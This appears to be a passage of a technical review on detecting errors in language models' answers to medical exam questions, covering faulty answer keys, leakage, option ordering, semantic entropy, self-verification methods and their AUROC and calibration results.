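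Nananukul and Kejriwal found 107 questions across four datasets that all twelve of their main models missed. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer, which the key marked wrong. Twelve of the 107 came from MedQA and 48 from MedMCQA, so the other eleven models also missed about 18% of the questions the best model missed on MedQA and about 30% of those it missed on MedMCQA. Some of these questions are surely just hard rather than wrongly keyed, and models with similar training data can share a misconception.

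As a check, a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audited the answer keys of 612 questions: the 107, another 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 that every model had answered correctly. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, re-examined every objection. After this review, 125 objections remained, 65 of them among the 107 and none among the 60. Excluding those 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three percentage points. Roughly a quarter of the best model's counted errors were on questions with a doubtful key. An AI auditor may make the same mistakes as the models it checks, so clinicians should repeat the audit before anyone relies on that figure.

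### What faulty keys do to the AUROC

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 30 wrong, but a faulty answer key also marks 30 of its correct answers as wrong. Measured against the key, the model has 60 errors and 94% accuracy.

Now take a perfect detector, which gives each of the 30 real errors a higher uncertainty score than any right answer. Each real error wins all its pairs against the 940 answers marked right. The 30 misjudged answers are ordinary right answers as far as the detector is concerned, so on average they win half their pairs. The measured AUROC is (30 × 1 + 30 × 0.5) ÷ 60 = 0.75. More generally, if r is the share of counted errors that are real:

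measured AUROC = r × true AUROC + (1 − r) × 0.5

Better models make fewer real errors, but the number of faulty keys stays the same. The table keeps it at 30 per 1,000:

| Real errors per 1,000 | Accuracy according to the key | Perfect detector | Detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 80% | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 70 | 90% | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 94% | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 96% | 0.63 | 0.58 |

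An unchanged detector appears to get worse as the model improves. Someone comparing a 2023 model with a 2026 one could easily conclude that uncertainty methods fail on strong models, when errors in the answer key caused much of the decline. If a quarter of the best model's counted errors are faults in the key, a perfect detector would score about 0.88.

The formula assumes that the misjudged answers look like other right answers, which may not be true. If a question is missing its ECG, the model may be uncertain, and the detector is credited with catching an error when the question is at fault. If every misjudged answer ranks above every answer marked right, the perfect detector scores 1. If an easy question simply has the wrong letter in its key, the model will be very confident, and its answer will rank below most others. If all 30 misjudged answers rank at the very bottom, the AUROC falls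 to 0.5.

Selective risk has the same problem. If the perfect detector passes all 30 real errors to a clinician, the system answers the other 970 questions correctly, but 30 of those answers still count as wrong because the key is faulty. The measured risk in this example can't fall below about 3.1%.

A remedy that takes little work is to have physicians recheck only the answers that the key marks wrong, which would be 60 here instead of 1,000. They would miss cases where the model and a faulty key agree on the same wrong answer, but adding five such cases lowers the perfect detector's score only from 0.75 to 0.747, because they are so few among the answers marked right. Ideally, the reviewers would not know which answer came from the model, since a fluent explanation could sway them.

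### Leaked questions and the order of options

Both datasets have been on the public web for years, so models may have seen the questions in training. MedQA's random split makes this harder to control, because similar questions can land in both the training and test sets. Pal and colleagues note that exams tend to repeat questions, so they split MedMCQA by exam. They also dropped development and test questions whose wording nearly matched another question.

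Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for leakage by showing models only the four options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The best model produced a question that tested the same knowledge for 30% of MedQA and 22% of MedMCQA. On average, models were 7.4 points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct. But when AI raters examined 120 successful reconstructions, they judged that 107 could have been inferred from the options and textbook knowledge, and found no telltale details from the originals in any of them. In another test, models had to complete a question from its first half. Naming the dataset didn't affect how closely their completions matched the real wording. The models evidently can't recite the questions, though they could still have memorized an answer without the question's wording.

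Leakage of test questions into training data could make a detector look better than it is. If a model has memorised some answers, it gives them correctly and with high confidence, which widens the confidence gap between right and wrong answers. This benefit would disappear with a new patient, whose case the model has not seen. Where the published key is wrong, a model that memorised it would repeat the mistake confidently and be marked correct.

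The order of the options also affects scores. Warner and colleagues ran most of their multiple-choice tests three times, once in the original order and twice with the options shuffled. Scores changed most for small models, but they changed for larger ones too. On a set of 100 unusual medical questions, the score of xAI's Grok 4 varied by 11 points between orders and by only 2 when the order stayed fixed. GPT-5.1's score varied by 5 and 3 points, which could easily be chance on so few questions.

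If the order of the options never changes, a model that leans towards option B when it doesn't know the answer will choose B repeatedly. Its wrong answer will then look like a reproducible error, and uncertainty methods that rely on disagreement between attempts will miss it. An easy way to expose some of these errors would be to shuffle the options between attempts and compare the chosen text instead of the letter, since the model's answers would then disagree.

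### Harder questions in MedXpertQA

Zuo and colleagues built MedXpertQA because models were already scoring close to the maximum on older exams. Its text part has 2,450 questions with ten options each, taken from licensing exams and from the board exams of 17 American specialties. They started with 26,675 text questions and kept those that were difficult for both people and eight AI models. They dropped any question that one of the weaker models answered correctly in all four attempts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then reworded the questions to reduce leakage and wrote extra wrong options. Licensed physicians reviewed all the questions, including a companion set that uses images. Across both sets, they removed 223 questions and corrected most of the others they had flagged.

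The 61 models Warner and colleagues tested averaged about 24% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. Even a model that got 70% right would make 735 errors, enough to measure an AUROC to within about 0.02. Entropy can reach 2.30 over ten options but only 1.39 over four, so a cut-off chosen on MedQA doesn't apply here.

Selecting for difficulty also selects for faulty keys, because models and people tend to be marked wrong when the key is wrong. If 3% of the original questions had a faulty key and half of those survived the filters, there would be 400 of them, about 15% of the questions left before the physicians' review. The extra options add to the risk, since an option that a model wrote as wrong may be defensible. The physicians' review is therefore essential, but difficult questions are harder to review well. In *MedPAIR* (Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025), 36 physician trainees answered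 questions from four difficult sets, with three in eight questions coming from MedXpertQA, and only 47% of their 6,224 answers matched the key.

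## Entropy and self-verification tested on all three datasets

In *Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering*, Wu, Yu and Zhou (2024) ran an early comparison of detectors on PubMedQA, MedQA and MedMCQA together. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's open model Llama 2 Chat and drew five samples per question at temperature 0.5. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the methods are still in use.

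The comparison covered seven uncertainty scores. Four come from the sampled answers, and three come from having the model check its own explanation. Two-phase Verification, a checking method the team proposed, had the best overall AUROC, 0.586, which isn't much better than guessing.

### Scores from the sampled answers

Lexical similarity is the simplest of the seven. It compares the wording of every pair of sampled answers and averages the results:

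lexical similarity = Σ similarity(sᵢ, sⱼ) ÷ number of pairs

Five answers make ten pairs. If the average similarity across the pairs is low, the answers differ and the uncertainty is high. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) measures similarity with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. ROUGE-L does not account for meaning, so "Give the patient potassium" and "Never give the patient potassium", which share four words in order, score 0.89 out of 1.

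Predictive entropy uses the model's probabilities instead of its wording. In principle it sums over every text s that the model could write in reply to a question x. That is impossible to compute, so researchers estimate it from K sampled answers:

predictive entropy = −Σ p(s | x) ln p(s | x) ≈ −(1/K) Σ ln p(sₖ | x)

This estimate makes long answers look uncertain just because they are long. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer contributes 1.05 to the sum and a 100-token answer contributes 10.5. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, therefore divide by the number of tokens Nₖ:

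length-normalised entropy ≈ −(1/K) Σ (1/Nₖ) ln p(sₖ | x)

Both answers now contribute 0.105. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this assumes an answer's uncertainty should not depend on its length, which is sometimes false. In their tests, normalising made a large difference on one set of general questions and none on another.

Neither the total negative log-probability nor the per-token average accounts for which token the model was unsure about. If the model gives 99 tokens of a 100-token explanation a probability of 0.99 and the name of the drug a probability of 0.3, the total is 2.2. If it gives every token of another 100-token explanation a probability of 0.97, the total is 3.0. The second explanation therefore looks more uncertain, although the model was nearly sure of every word, including the drug. Dividing both totals by 100 to get the averages doesn't change which explanation scores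 higher.

Wu and colleagues also tested semantic entropy, which had done well on general questions. Kuhn and colleagues had tried it with a 30-billion-parameter model and measured AUROCs of 0.83 on trivia and 0.77 on questions about a supplied passage. They found a temperature of 0.5 worked best, because lower temperatures gave too little variety and higher ones gave too many wrong answers.

### Having the model check its own explanation

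In the most direct check, the model writes a step-by-step explanation and then judges each step true or false. A weakness of this check is that models tend to agree with statements they are shown. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) gives examples in which ChatGPT agreed with a claim posed as a yes/no question whether or not the claim was true.

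Their method, Chain-of-Verification, asks open questions instead. It has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would check the facts in it.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft in the light of the answers.

ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg when asked to list politicians born in New York, but when asked where each was born, it correctly answered Chicago and Boston. A 65-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern across many questions. Only about 17% of the names in its lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly. A narrow question seems to retrieve knowledge that the model fails to use in a longer answer.

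The model's context must not include the draft during the third step, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes when they are in its context. Dhuliawala and colleagues measured the share of facts in short biographies that a reference source supported. It was 55.9% without checking, 60.8% when the draft was in the model's context, and 63.7% when the model answered each question separately. Adding a step that explicitly compared the answers with the draft raised it to 71.4%.

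The correction also removes right answers. On the lists of people, the best variant cut the average number of wrong names per question from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38. In a medical answer, losing a third of the correct content could be as bad as the errors. The method avoids this problem when used as a detector, because a mismatch raises the uncertainty score without changing the answer. Detection may also be the more achievable goal. In *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues report a pre-registered test of seven open models in which deliberate multi-step prompting did not prevent unreliable answers.

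Two-phase Verification changes how the mismatch is found:

1. The model answers the medical question and explains its answer step by step.
2. It writes a check question for each factual statement in the explanation.
3. It answers each check question alone, without seeing the explanation.
4. It answers each check question again with its own statement in view.
5. An entailment model, a smaller program that judges whether one text implies or contradicts another, compares the two answers.

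The uncertainty score is the share of statements for which the two answers are inconsistent:

uncertainty = inconsistent statements ÷ statements checked

The paper's example is about ringed sideroblasts, which are immature red blood cells with a ring of iron-filled mitochondria around the nucleus. They are typical of sideroblastic anaemia, in which the cell has iron but can't build it into haemoglobin. Suppose a model's explanation falsely states that they are a sign of iron deficiency. A check question could be "In which condition do ringed sideroblasts appear?" The model answers "iron deficiency" when given the statement with the question, but "sideroblastic anaemia" when given only the question. The entailment model finds a contradiction, and if the explanation's other three statements pass, the uncertainty is 0.25.

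A model that can see its own statement will mostly repeat it, so the advantage of the second answer is probably practical. Two replies to the same question have a similar form, which makes them easier to compare than a reply and a sentence from the middle of an explanation. The comparison still depends on the entailment model. When Kuhn and colleagues checked theirs by hand, it was right 93% to 96% of the time, but that was on short answers to general questions, and medical replies can differ by one unfamiliar word.

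An explanation with four statements can only score 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so many right and wrong answers will tie. The score also weights every statement equally, so one false statement among four counts as 0.25 whether it decided the answer or was a passing remark.

### A small lead on a weak model

Across all datasets and both model sizes, Two-phase Verification had an AUROC of 0.586, Chain-of-Verification 0.567 and semantic entropy 0.533. Wu and colleagues conclude that existing methods perform poorly on medical questions.

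Two-phase Verification came first in only three of the six comparisons across three datasets and two model sizes, but it was still the best choice for someone who had to pick one method in advance.

The team reports no confidence intervals and doesn't say how many MedQA and MedMCQA questions it used. *SENECA* (2026), a later work on entropy scores, gives a 95% interval for each AUROC. By a rough calculation, the AUROC for the 7B model would have a margin of error of about ±0.03 if the team used the full MedQA test set, and about ±0.05 on the 500 test questions of PubMedQA. Combining six results narrows the margin, but the difference between two methods could still easily be off by 0.02, which is Two-phase Verification's entire lead over Chain-of-Verification. Its lead of 0.053 over semantic entropy is more likely to be real, unless the samples were small.

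The abstract links model size to reliability, saying that larger models tend to give better results. But four of the seven methods had a lower average AUROC with the 13B model than with the 7B one. The general claim may still be right, but two sizes of one model aren't enough to show it. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a later comparison on clinical questions with a wider range of models, found that larger models tended to give more reliable uncertainty estimates, especially when asked to state their confidence. The trend was weaker for semantic entropy.

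A bigger problem is the 7B model's low accuracy. It answered 65% of PubMedQA questions correctly, while always answering "yes" would score 55%. It answered 34.3% of MedMCQA questions and 29.9% of MedQA questions correctly, while guessing among four options would score 25%.

Accuracy that low limits what any detector can do. Suppose a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest at random from four options. To get 29.9% right on MedQA, it only has to know 6.5% of the answers, and the other 23.4% are lucky guesses. Now give it a detector that recognises every guess. The known answers, about 22% of the right ones, all rank below the wrong answers in uncertainty. The lucky guesses tie with the wrong answers, because nothing distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one until somebody looks at the key:

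AUROC = 0.22 × 1 + 0.78 × 0.5 = 0.61

The same calculation for MedMCQA gives 0.68. These figures aren't strict limits, because real models have partial knowledge rather than being either certain or guessing. But they suggest that the poor results reflect Llama 2 as much as the detectors. A model that answers 90% of the questions correctly makes few lucky guesses, and the same methods could do considerably better or worse on it.

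### When both answers repeat the same mistake

Two-phase Verification assumes that if a statement in the model's explanation is false, the model will contradict it when asked about it separately. That is plausible if the model has learned that ringed sideroblasts indicate sideroblastic anaemia but wrote something else in a long explanation. But if it has wrongly learned that they indicate iron deficiency, it will reply "iron deficiency" both with and without the statement in view. The two answers agree, so the measured uncertainty is zero. Hiding the explanation stops the model from copying its mistake, but doesn't change the association stored in its weights.

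*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the same criticism of Chain-of-Verification, which may confirm wrong answers when it has no outside information. The reverse error also happens when a model writes a true statement given the whole case but then gets the isolated question wrong. This counts as an inconsistency and raises the uncertainty of a good answer.

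In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often hiding a model's earlier answer fails to help. They tested six small open models on questions about medical images. When a model got a question wrong, they asked it to solve the question again in a fresh conversation, without that answer. In 79.0% of cases, it made the same mistake or a compatible one. When they instead showed the models their wrong answers and asked whether these were correct, the models accepted 71.0% on average.

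Some of this is leniency, since a model that approves everything will also approve its own errors. To separate leniency from a bias towards a model's own answers, Jin, Zhao and colleagues had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had produced them. After adjusting for each model's leniency and how convincing its errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the model had produced the answer itself. Misreading a scan is different from misremembering a fact, so the figures may not carry over to MedQA, though the mechanism probably does. Tan and colleagues also had models judge whether their own answers were true, using trivia and science questions. The AUROC was 0.67 to 0.85 on errors that varied between attempts and 0.53 to 0.75 on errors that the model repeated every time.

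Asking a narrower question works better than asking for a second opinion on the whole question, but it still misses most errors. In another test, Jin, Zhao and colleagues reduced each accepted answer to one visible detail that would distinguish it from a rival answer. The model described that detail without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule decided whether to keep the original answer. This rejected 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers and 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones.

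An explanation can also lead to the wrong option without containing a false statement. The annotators in Roy and colleagues' study found no error in a substantial portion of GPT-4's wrong answers on MedQA. Two-phase Verification checks the statements, not the choice between options, so it would give those answers low uncertainty even if every check worked.

The obvious remedy is to check statements against an outside source instead of the model's memory. Wu and colleagues tried this with passages retrieved from Wikipedia, without success, but better sources may work. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) checked each claim against cardiology guidelines and had the model correct those that failed, which left genuine errors in 1.7% of final answers.

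### Weighting the words that matter

Another approach keeps predictive entropy but tries to correct for the way it treats every word alike. In *Word-Sequence Entropy*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024) deleted each word of an answer in turn and measured how much the meaning changed. Their example is a sentence that names mother-to-child transmission as the main way children get HIV. Deleting "mother-to-child" changes the meaning a great deal, while deleting "the" changes almost nothing. In a Llama 2 model's answers to MedMCQA questions, words that could be deleted with little change in meaning accounted for most of the total entropy.

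Word-sequence entropy multiplies each token's contribution by the relevance of the word it belongs to:

uncertainty of one answer = Σ relevance(word) × (−ln p(token))

In the example with the drug name, the 0.3 would count almost fully and the 99 easy tokens would count for little, so that explanation would become the more uncertain of the two. A second adjustment works on whole answers. It treats an answer as more probable if the other samples resemble it:

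adjusted uncertainty = −ln(p(answer) + R ÷ d)

R is the sum of the answer's similarity to each other sample, weighted by that sample's probability, and d is a constant that Wang, Duan and colleagues set to 0.001. If five answers are equally probable and each pair has a similarity of 0.5, R ÷ d is 2,000 times the answer's own probability. Because d is so small, the adjustment makes the score depend heavily on how similar the samples are to each other.

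They tested it on seven open models of 7 billion parameters, with five samples at temperature 0.5 as in Wu and colleagues' experiment. The models wrote free-text answers. These are the average AUROCs, with the full method combining both adjustments:

| Dataset | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy | Word-sequence entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 0.603 | 0.617 | 0.653 |
| MedQA | 0.501 | 0.539 | 0.584 |
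| MedMCQA | 0.496 | 0.514 | 0.554 |

Word-sequence entropy consistently outperforms the methods it was compared with. On the two exam datasets, ordinary predictive entropy is no better than chance, and weighting the words raises it to roughly the level Two-phase Verification reached overall in the other experiment. The answers were marked differently in the two experiments, so their results aren't directly comparable.

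Wang, Duan and colleagues had no option letter to compare with the key, so they counted an answer as correct if its similarity to a reference answer was above 0.5. The table uses a language model's estimate of similarity. They also scored the same answers with ROUGE-L, and some results changed greatly. For the model Vicuna on PubMedQA, the AUROC of predictive entropy was 0.66 with the language model's estimate and 0.34 with ROUGE-L, while that of the word-level part of the new method rose from 0.61 to 0.89. Very few answers probably counted as correct under ROUGE-L, which would make the AUROC unstable. On a set of questions about COVID-19, 8% of another model's answers counted as correct under ROUGE-L, compared with 30% under the language model's estimate.

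Answer length adds to the problem because long answers get high predictive entropy and also overlap less with short references, which makes them more likely to be marked wrong. The detector can then seem to find errors when it has only found long answers. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove that a bias shared by the uncertainty score and the marking distorts AUROC rankings. They compared seven ways of marking answers and found that a language-model judge was the least affected by length. Word-sequence entropy may well be a real improvement, but measuring its size would require marking answers against the answer key or having clinicians mark them.

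### Better calibration from the same checks

Martinez (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA*, built Two-phase Verification into a larger system. Four copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model each receive instructions to answer as a specialist in lungs, the heart, the nervous system or digestion. Each gives an answer, an explanation and a stated confidence, and then answers four check questions about its explanation in both ways. The system multiplies the stated confidence by the share of checks that came out consistent:

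score = stated confidence × (1 − share of inconsistent checks)

A specialist with 90% confidence and two inconsistent checks out of four gets a score of 45%. The system adds up the scores for each option and picks the one with the highest total. Its final confidence also depends on how much the specialists agree.

To see which part did what, Martinez ran the lung specialist alone and all four specialists together, each with and without verification. These are the results on 250 questions from each exam dataset:

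| System | MedQA ECE | MedQA AUROC | MedMCQA ECE | MedMCQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 0.355 | 0.574 | 0.469 | 0.536 |
| One specialist, verified | 0.178 | 0.556 | 0.271 | 0.503 |
| Four specialists | 0.336 | 0.587 | 0.433 | 0.562 |
| Four specialists, verified | 0.091 | 0.630 | 0.176 | 0.594 |

For a single specialist on MedQA, verification halved the calibration error but lowered the AUROC from 0.574 to 0.556. Confidence scores matched actual accuracy more closely but were no better for telling wrong answers from right ones. On MedMCQA, the AUROC fell to 0.503, about the same as random guessing.

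This can happen because the unverified specialist was overconfident. On MedQA, its stated confidence averaged 90%, but it got only 54% right. Verification lowered the average to 42%, which is too low but closer to 54%. Multiplying every stated confidence by 0.6 would have brought the average to 54% without any checks, and wouldn't have changed the AUROC. Choosing the 0.6 requires some answers already known to be right or wrong, and Martinez left out such methods because the system is meant for settings where no such answers are available. The comparison would still have been useful, since it would show how much of the improvement comes from the checks and how much from lowering inflated confidence.

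There is some reason to suspect the second. The drop from 90% to 42% means about half the checks came out inconsistent. The system compares the two replies by counting shared words, not with an entailment model. After leaving out common words such as "the", it treats the replies as consistent if the shared words make up more than 40% of all the different words in both. "Insulin lowers blood potassium" and "Insulin raises blood potassium" share three words out of five, so they count as consistent even though they contradict each other. "High potassium" and "hyperkalaemia" mean the same thing but count as inconsistent because they share no words. Many of the inconsistencies may therefore be differences in wording, which would lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

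The full system did better on both measures, with an ECE of 0.091 and an AUROC of 0.630 on MedQA. Martinez attributes the better calibration to verification and the better ranking to the use of several specialists. The table doesn't quite support the claim about ranking, since going from one specialist to four raised the MedQA AUROC by only 0.013, and adding verification to the four raised it by another 0.043. If the AUROC gain is real, it comes from combining several specialists with verification.

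The full system's improvement in AUROC over the single specialist on MedQA may not be real. The 95% intervals overlap, running from 0.533 to 0.616 for the single specialist and from 0.561 to 0.699 for the full system, so Martinez calls the improvement in ranking directional, not conclusive. The improvement in ECE on MedQA is well outside the margin of error. Something has gone wrong with the intervals on MedMCQA, where the single specialist's ECE is 0.469 but its interval ends at 0.439. The ECE itself looks right, because it equals the gap between the average confidence of 89.7% and the accuracy of 42.8%.

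The questions weren't typical either, because Martinez selected ones on which the specialists disagreed. This explains why a model of this kind got only half of them right. The main text describes all the questions this way, but according to the appendix, the sets also include a random sample on which the specialists agreed. The search was set to stop at 220 questions with disagreement and 60 with agreement, so a set of 250 probably has at least 30 with agreement. The results don't show how the system would do on ordinary exam questions.

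Adding verification to the four specialists lowered accuracy on MedMCQA from 46.8% to 44.0%. Martinez attributes this to specialists that reasoned consistently but wrongly, so they kept their high scores and could outweigh a correct majority. A specialist answering a short factual question has little chance to contradict itself.

With all this checking, the full system took 833 minutes to answer the 250 MedQA questions on one graphics card, compared with 116 minutes for a single specialist. In 833 minutes, the single specialist could have answered every question about seven times. Martinez didn't test whether disagreement among those answers would have been as good a warning.

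## Disagreement among repeated answers

The simplest check is to ask a model the same question several times and compare the answers, which doesn't require writing check questions. If the answers differ, at least some of them are wrong. Semantic entropy turns the differences into an uncertainty score. It did poorly with Llama 2 in Wu and colleagues' comparison, with an AUROC of 0.533, but with newer models its AUROC has ranged from 0.56 to about 0.9, depending largely on the questions.

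### Grouping answers by meaning

Farquhar and colleagues compute semantic entropy in three steps:

1. The model answers the question ten times at temperature 1.
2. An entailment model sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning.
3. A program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculates the entropy over the groups.

Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. "Give metoprolol" implies "give a beta blocker", because metoprolol is one, but the reverse doesn't hold, so these answers go into different groups. The entailment model also needs to see the question. The single word "Paris" implies nothing until one knows that somebody asked for the capital of France. The formulas are:

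P(group) = Σ P(answer), over the answers in the group

semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) ln P(group)

The program first rescales the group probabilities so that they add up to 1. If a provider doesn't release token probabilities, the program can instead use the share of the ten answers in each group. Farquhar and colleagues found that this simpler version worked about as well.

In one of their examples, a Llama 2 model is asked for the function of STARD10, a protein that carries lipids. It gives three different answers: that the protein regulates the cell's skeleton, that it blocks an enzyme involved in making sperm and egg cells, and that it regulates lipid metabolism. Each answer forms its own group. If the three groups were equally probable, the entropy would be ln 3, or about 1.10, and the detector would rightly flag the question.

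Strict grouping can also cause false alarms. For a question about when a television service was launched, some of a model's answers gave the full date and others only the year. The entailment model put these in separate groups, so a correct answer looked uncertain. The same could happen with medical answers that only sometimes include the dose.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 400 questions from BioASQ, an annual challenge in answering life-science questions, and on four non-medical datasets. They withheld the source passages because models given the passages made too few errors to study. Across six open models and all five datasets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without regard to meaning.

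That average is a poor guide to results on BioASQ. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports separate results for each dataset with Gemma 7B, an older Google model. On BioASQ, semantic entropy scored 0.842 and predictive entropy 0.678. On the other four datasets, the two differed by about 0.03 at most. Perhaps biomedical answers can be phrased in more ways, so predictive entropy picks up more variation unrelated to whether the answer is right.

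### Counting letters on multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions make the grouping trivial, because answers that choose the same option count as having the same meaning. Suppose a model answers a MedQA question ten times and chooses B seven times, D twice and A once:

semantic entropy = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

For ten answers to a four-option question, entropy is 0 if all the answers are the same and 1.37 if they are split as evenly as possible, 3-3-2-2. Entropy is 0.80 for a 7-2-1 split and 0.69 for a 5-5 split, so it indicates more doubt in the 7-2-1 case, even though the leading option has 70% of the answers there and only 50% in the other. Many doctors would worry more about the 5-5 split. Self-agreement, a simpler score, is the share of answers that choose the leading option, and it indicates more doubt in the 5-5 case.

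Ten answers can be divided among four options in only 23 ways, if it doesn't matter which option gets which share. Many questions will therefore have the same score, and the largest group of tied questions is usually the one where all ten answers agree. Sampling more answers would break some of these ties but would take more computation.

Entropy over options also ignores the explanations. If a model answers B ten times, giving a clot as the reason in five answers and an infection in the other five, the entropy is zero. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compared how consistently six models repeated their answers to clinical questions with how faithful their stated reasoning was. In all six, more consistent answers tended to come with less faithful reasoning (rank correlations between −0.32 and −0.65). A model that repeats an answer may be relying on a shortcut that fails for some patients.

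### Ten open models on exam questions

Testoni and Calixto's *Mind the Gap* tested semantic entropy with ten open models on 1,810 exam questions. Of these questions, 870 came from MedQA and MedMCQA, with 145 from each of six common specialties such as cardiology and paediatrics. The other 940 came from MedExQA, which covers five less common fields, including occupational therapy and clinical psychology. The models had 3 to 70 billion parameters. Six were general-purpose, two had extra medical training, and two wrote out long reasoning.

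Each model answered each question ten times at temperature 0.6, with the options in a new order each time. The shuffling exposes guesses based only on an option's position. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) shuffled the options in a similar way on graduate-level science questions and found that part of the agreement between repeated answers came from the options' positions.

The score therefore reflects instability from both random sampling and the order of the options. This helps detect errors, but it makes the results hard to compare with experiments that keep the order fixed.

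Semantic entropy performed best of the four scores in the main comparison, which also included two based on token probabilities and one based on stated confidence. On the common specialties, it had an AUROC of 0.837 for DeepSeek-R1-70B (a Llama model trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1) and 0.861 for s1.1-32B, the other reasoning model. The AUROCs of the token-probability scores were between 0.66 and 0.77 for the same two models.

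Testoni and Calixto also repeated the experiment at temperature 1. These are the results with semantic entropy, in order of accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.2% | 0.868 | 0.101 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.4% | 0.665 | 0.078 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 0.806 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 60.2% | 0.708 | 0.040 |
| Bio-Medical Llama 3 8B | 66.6% | 0.781 | 0.030 |
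| OpenBioLLM 70B | 69.9% | 0.856 | 0.093 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 76.7% | 0.898 | 0.119 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.4% | 0.858 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.4% | 0.873 | 0.040 |
| s1.1 32B | 83.7% | 0.852 | 0.081 |

AUROC is only weakly related to accuracy here. Mistral's two models have much lower AUROCs than Llama models of similar accuracy, and nobody has explained why. DeepSeek-R1-70B has the highest AUROC, but its accuracy is well below the roughly 85% it reached on the common specialties at temperature 0.6. Choosing a temperature may therefore mean accepting lower accuracy to detect wrong answers better.

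### A small model that ranks its errors well

The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, has the lowest accuracy in the table but one of the highest AUROCs. At temperature 0.6, its AUROC was the highest, significantly above that of second-place s1.1-32B (p = 0.03). It answered only about 51% of the obstetrics and gynaecology questions correctly, but an earlier version of *Mind the Gap* reports an AUROC of about 0.93 for it on those questions.

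A likely explanation is that more of a small model's errors vary between attempts, as Tan and colleagues found on trivia and science questions.

The small model's calibration was among the worst, though. If seven of its ten answers agree, the agreed answer might be right only half the time. A hospital could correct for this with enough marked answers, but the model would still get more than half the questions wrong. Its higher AUROC doesn't come close to making up for its lower accuracy. Suppose a detector catches 80% of each model's errors. Out of 1,000 questions, the small model makes 578 errors at temperature 1, so 116 get through, while s1.1-32B makes 163, so 33 get through.

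Disagreement among answers doesn't always reveal a small model's uncertainty either. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested small models on clinical questions worded in several ways and found that consistency and accuracy were independent of each other. Some models consistently gave clinically wrong answers. This doesn't contradict Testoni and Calixto's result, because they varied the random draws and the order of the options, not the wording. Together, the two results suggest that a test on one kind of variation can't be relied on for another.

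### Differences between specialties and question types

Testoni and Calixto conclude that the reliability of uncertainty scores depends on the specialty. DeepSeek-R1-70B was the most accurate model in paediatrics, at about 89%, but it was less well calibrated there than Llama 3.1 70B, which was about 85% accurate. OpenBioLLM, a medical model, gave good uncertainty estimates in biomedical engineering and poor ones in cardiology and infectious diseases.

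Results also varied by question type. A Llama model sorted the questions into six types, and its labels matched a human's on 94 of 100 questions. Definition questions were the easiest, perhaps because they resemble encyclopaedia entries that models saw in training. Questions about procedures and operations were the hardest. OpenBioLLM was the only model to answer more than 70% of these correctly, but it had the worst discrimination and calibration on them. The scores were generally worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on the types where models made more errors, which is where a warning would be most useful.

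Some of these differences are probably due to chance. The differences are clearest for three OpenAI models that Testoni and Calixto tested with semantic entropy alone. GPT-4.1, from 2025, had an AUROC of 0.90 in cardiology and 0.75 in gastroenterology. It answered about 90% of the questions correctly in both specialties, so it made only about 15 errors in each. With so few errors, each AUROC has a margin of error of more than 0.1 either way. In clinical psychology, where its AUROC was 0.95, GPT-4.1 made six or seven errors. Ranking the specialties reliably would take several times as many questions.

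Averages over the six common specialties are more reliable, at 0.79 for GPT-4.1 and 0.72 for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4.1 was more accurate on these questions than any of the ten open models, but semantic entropy was no better at finding its errors than theirs, and was clearly better at finding the errors of some open models.

In speech-language pathology, all ten open models and all three OpenAI models got between 27% and 35% of the questions right, where guessing would give 25%. GPT-4.1 scored at least 87% in every other field. A faulty answer key seems more likely than difficult questions, because strong models should still beat weak ones by more than a few points on questions that are only difficult. GPT-4.1's AUROC in this field was 0.50, as expected if the key were close to random.

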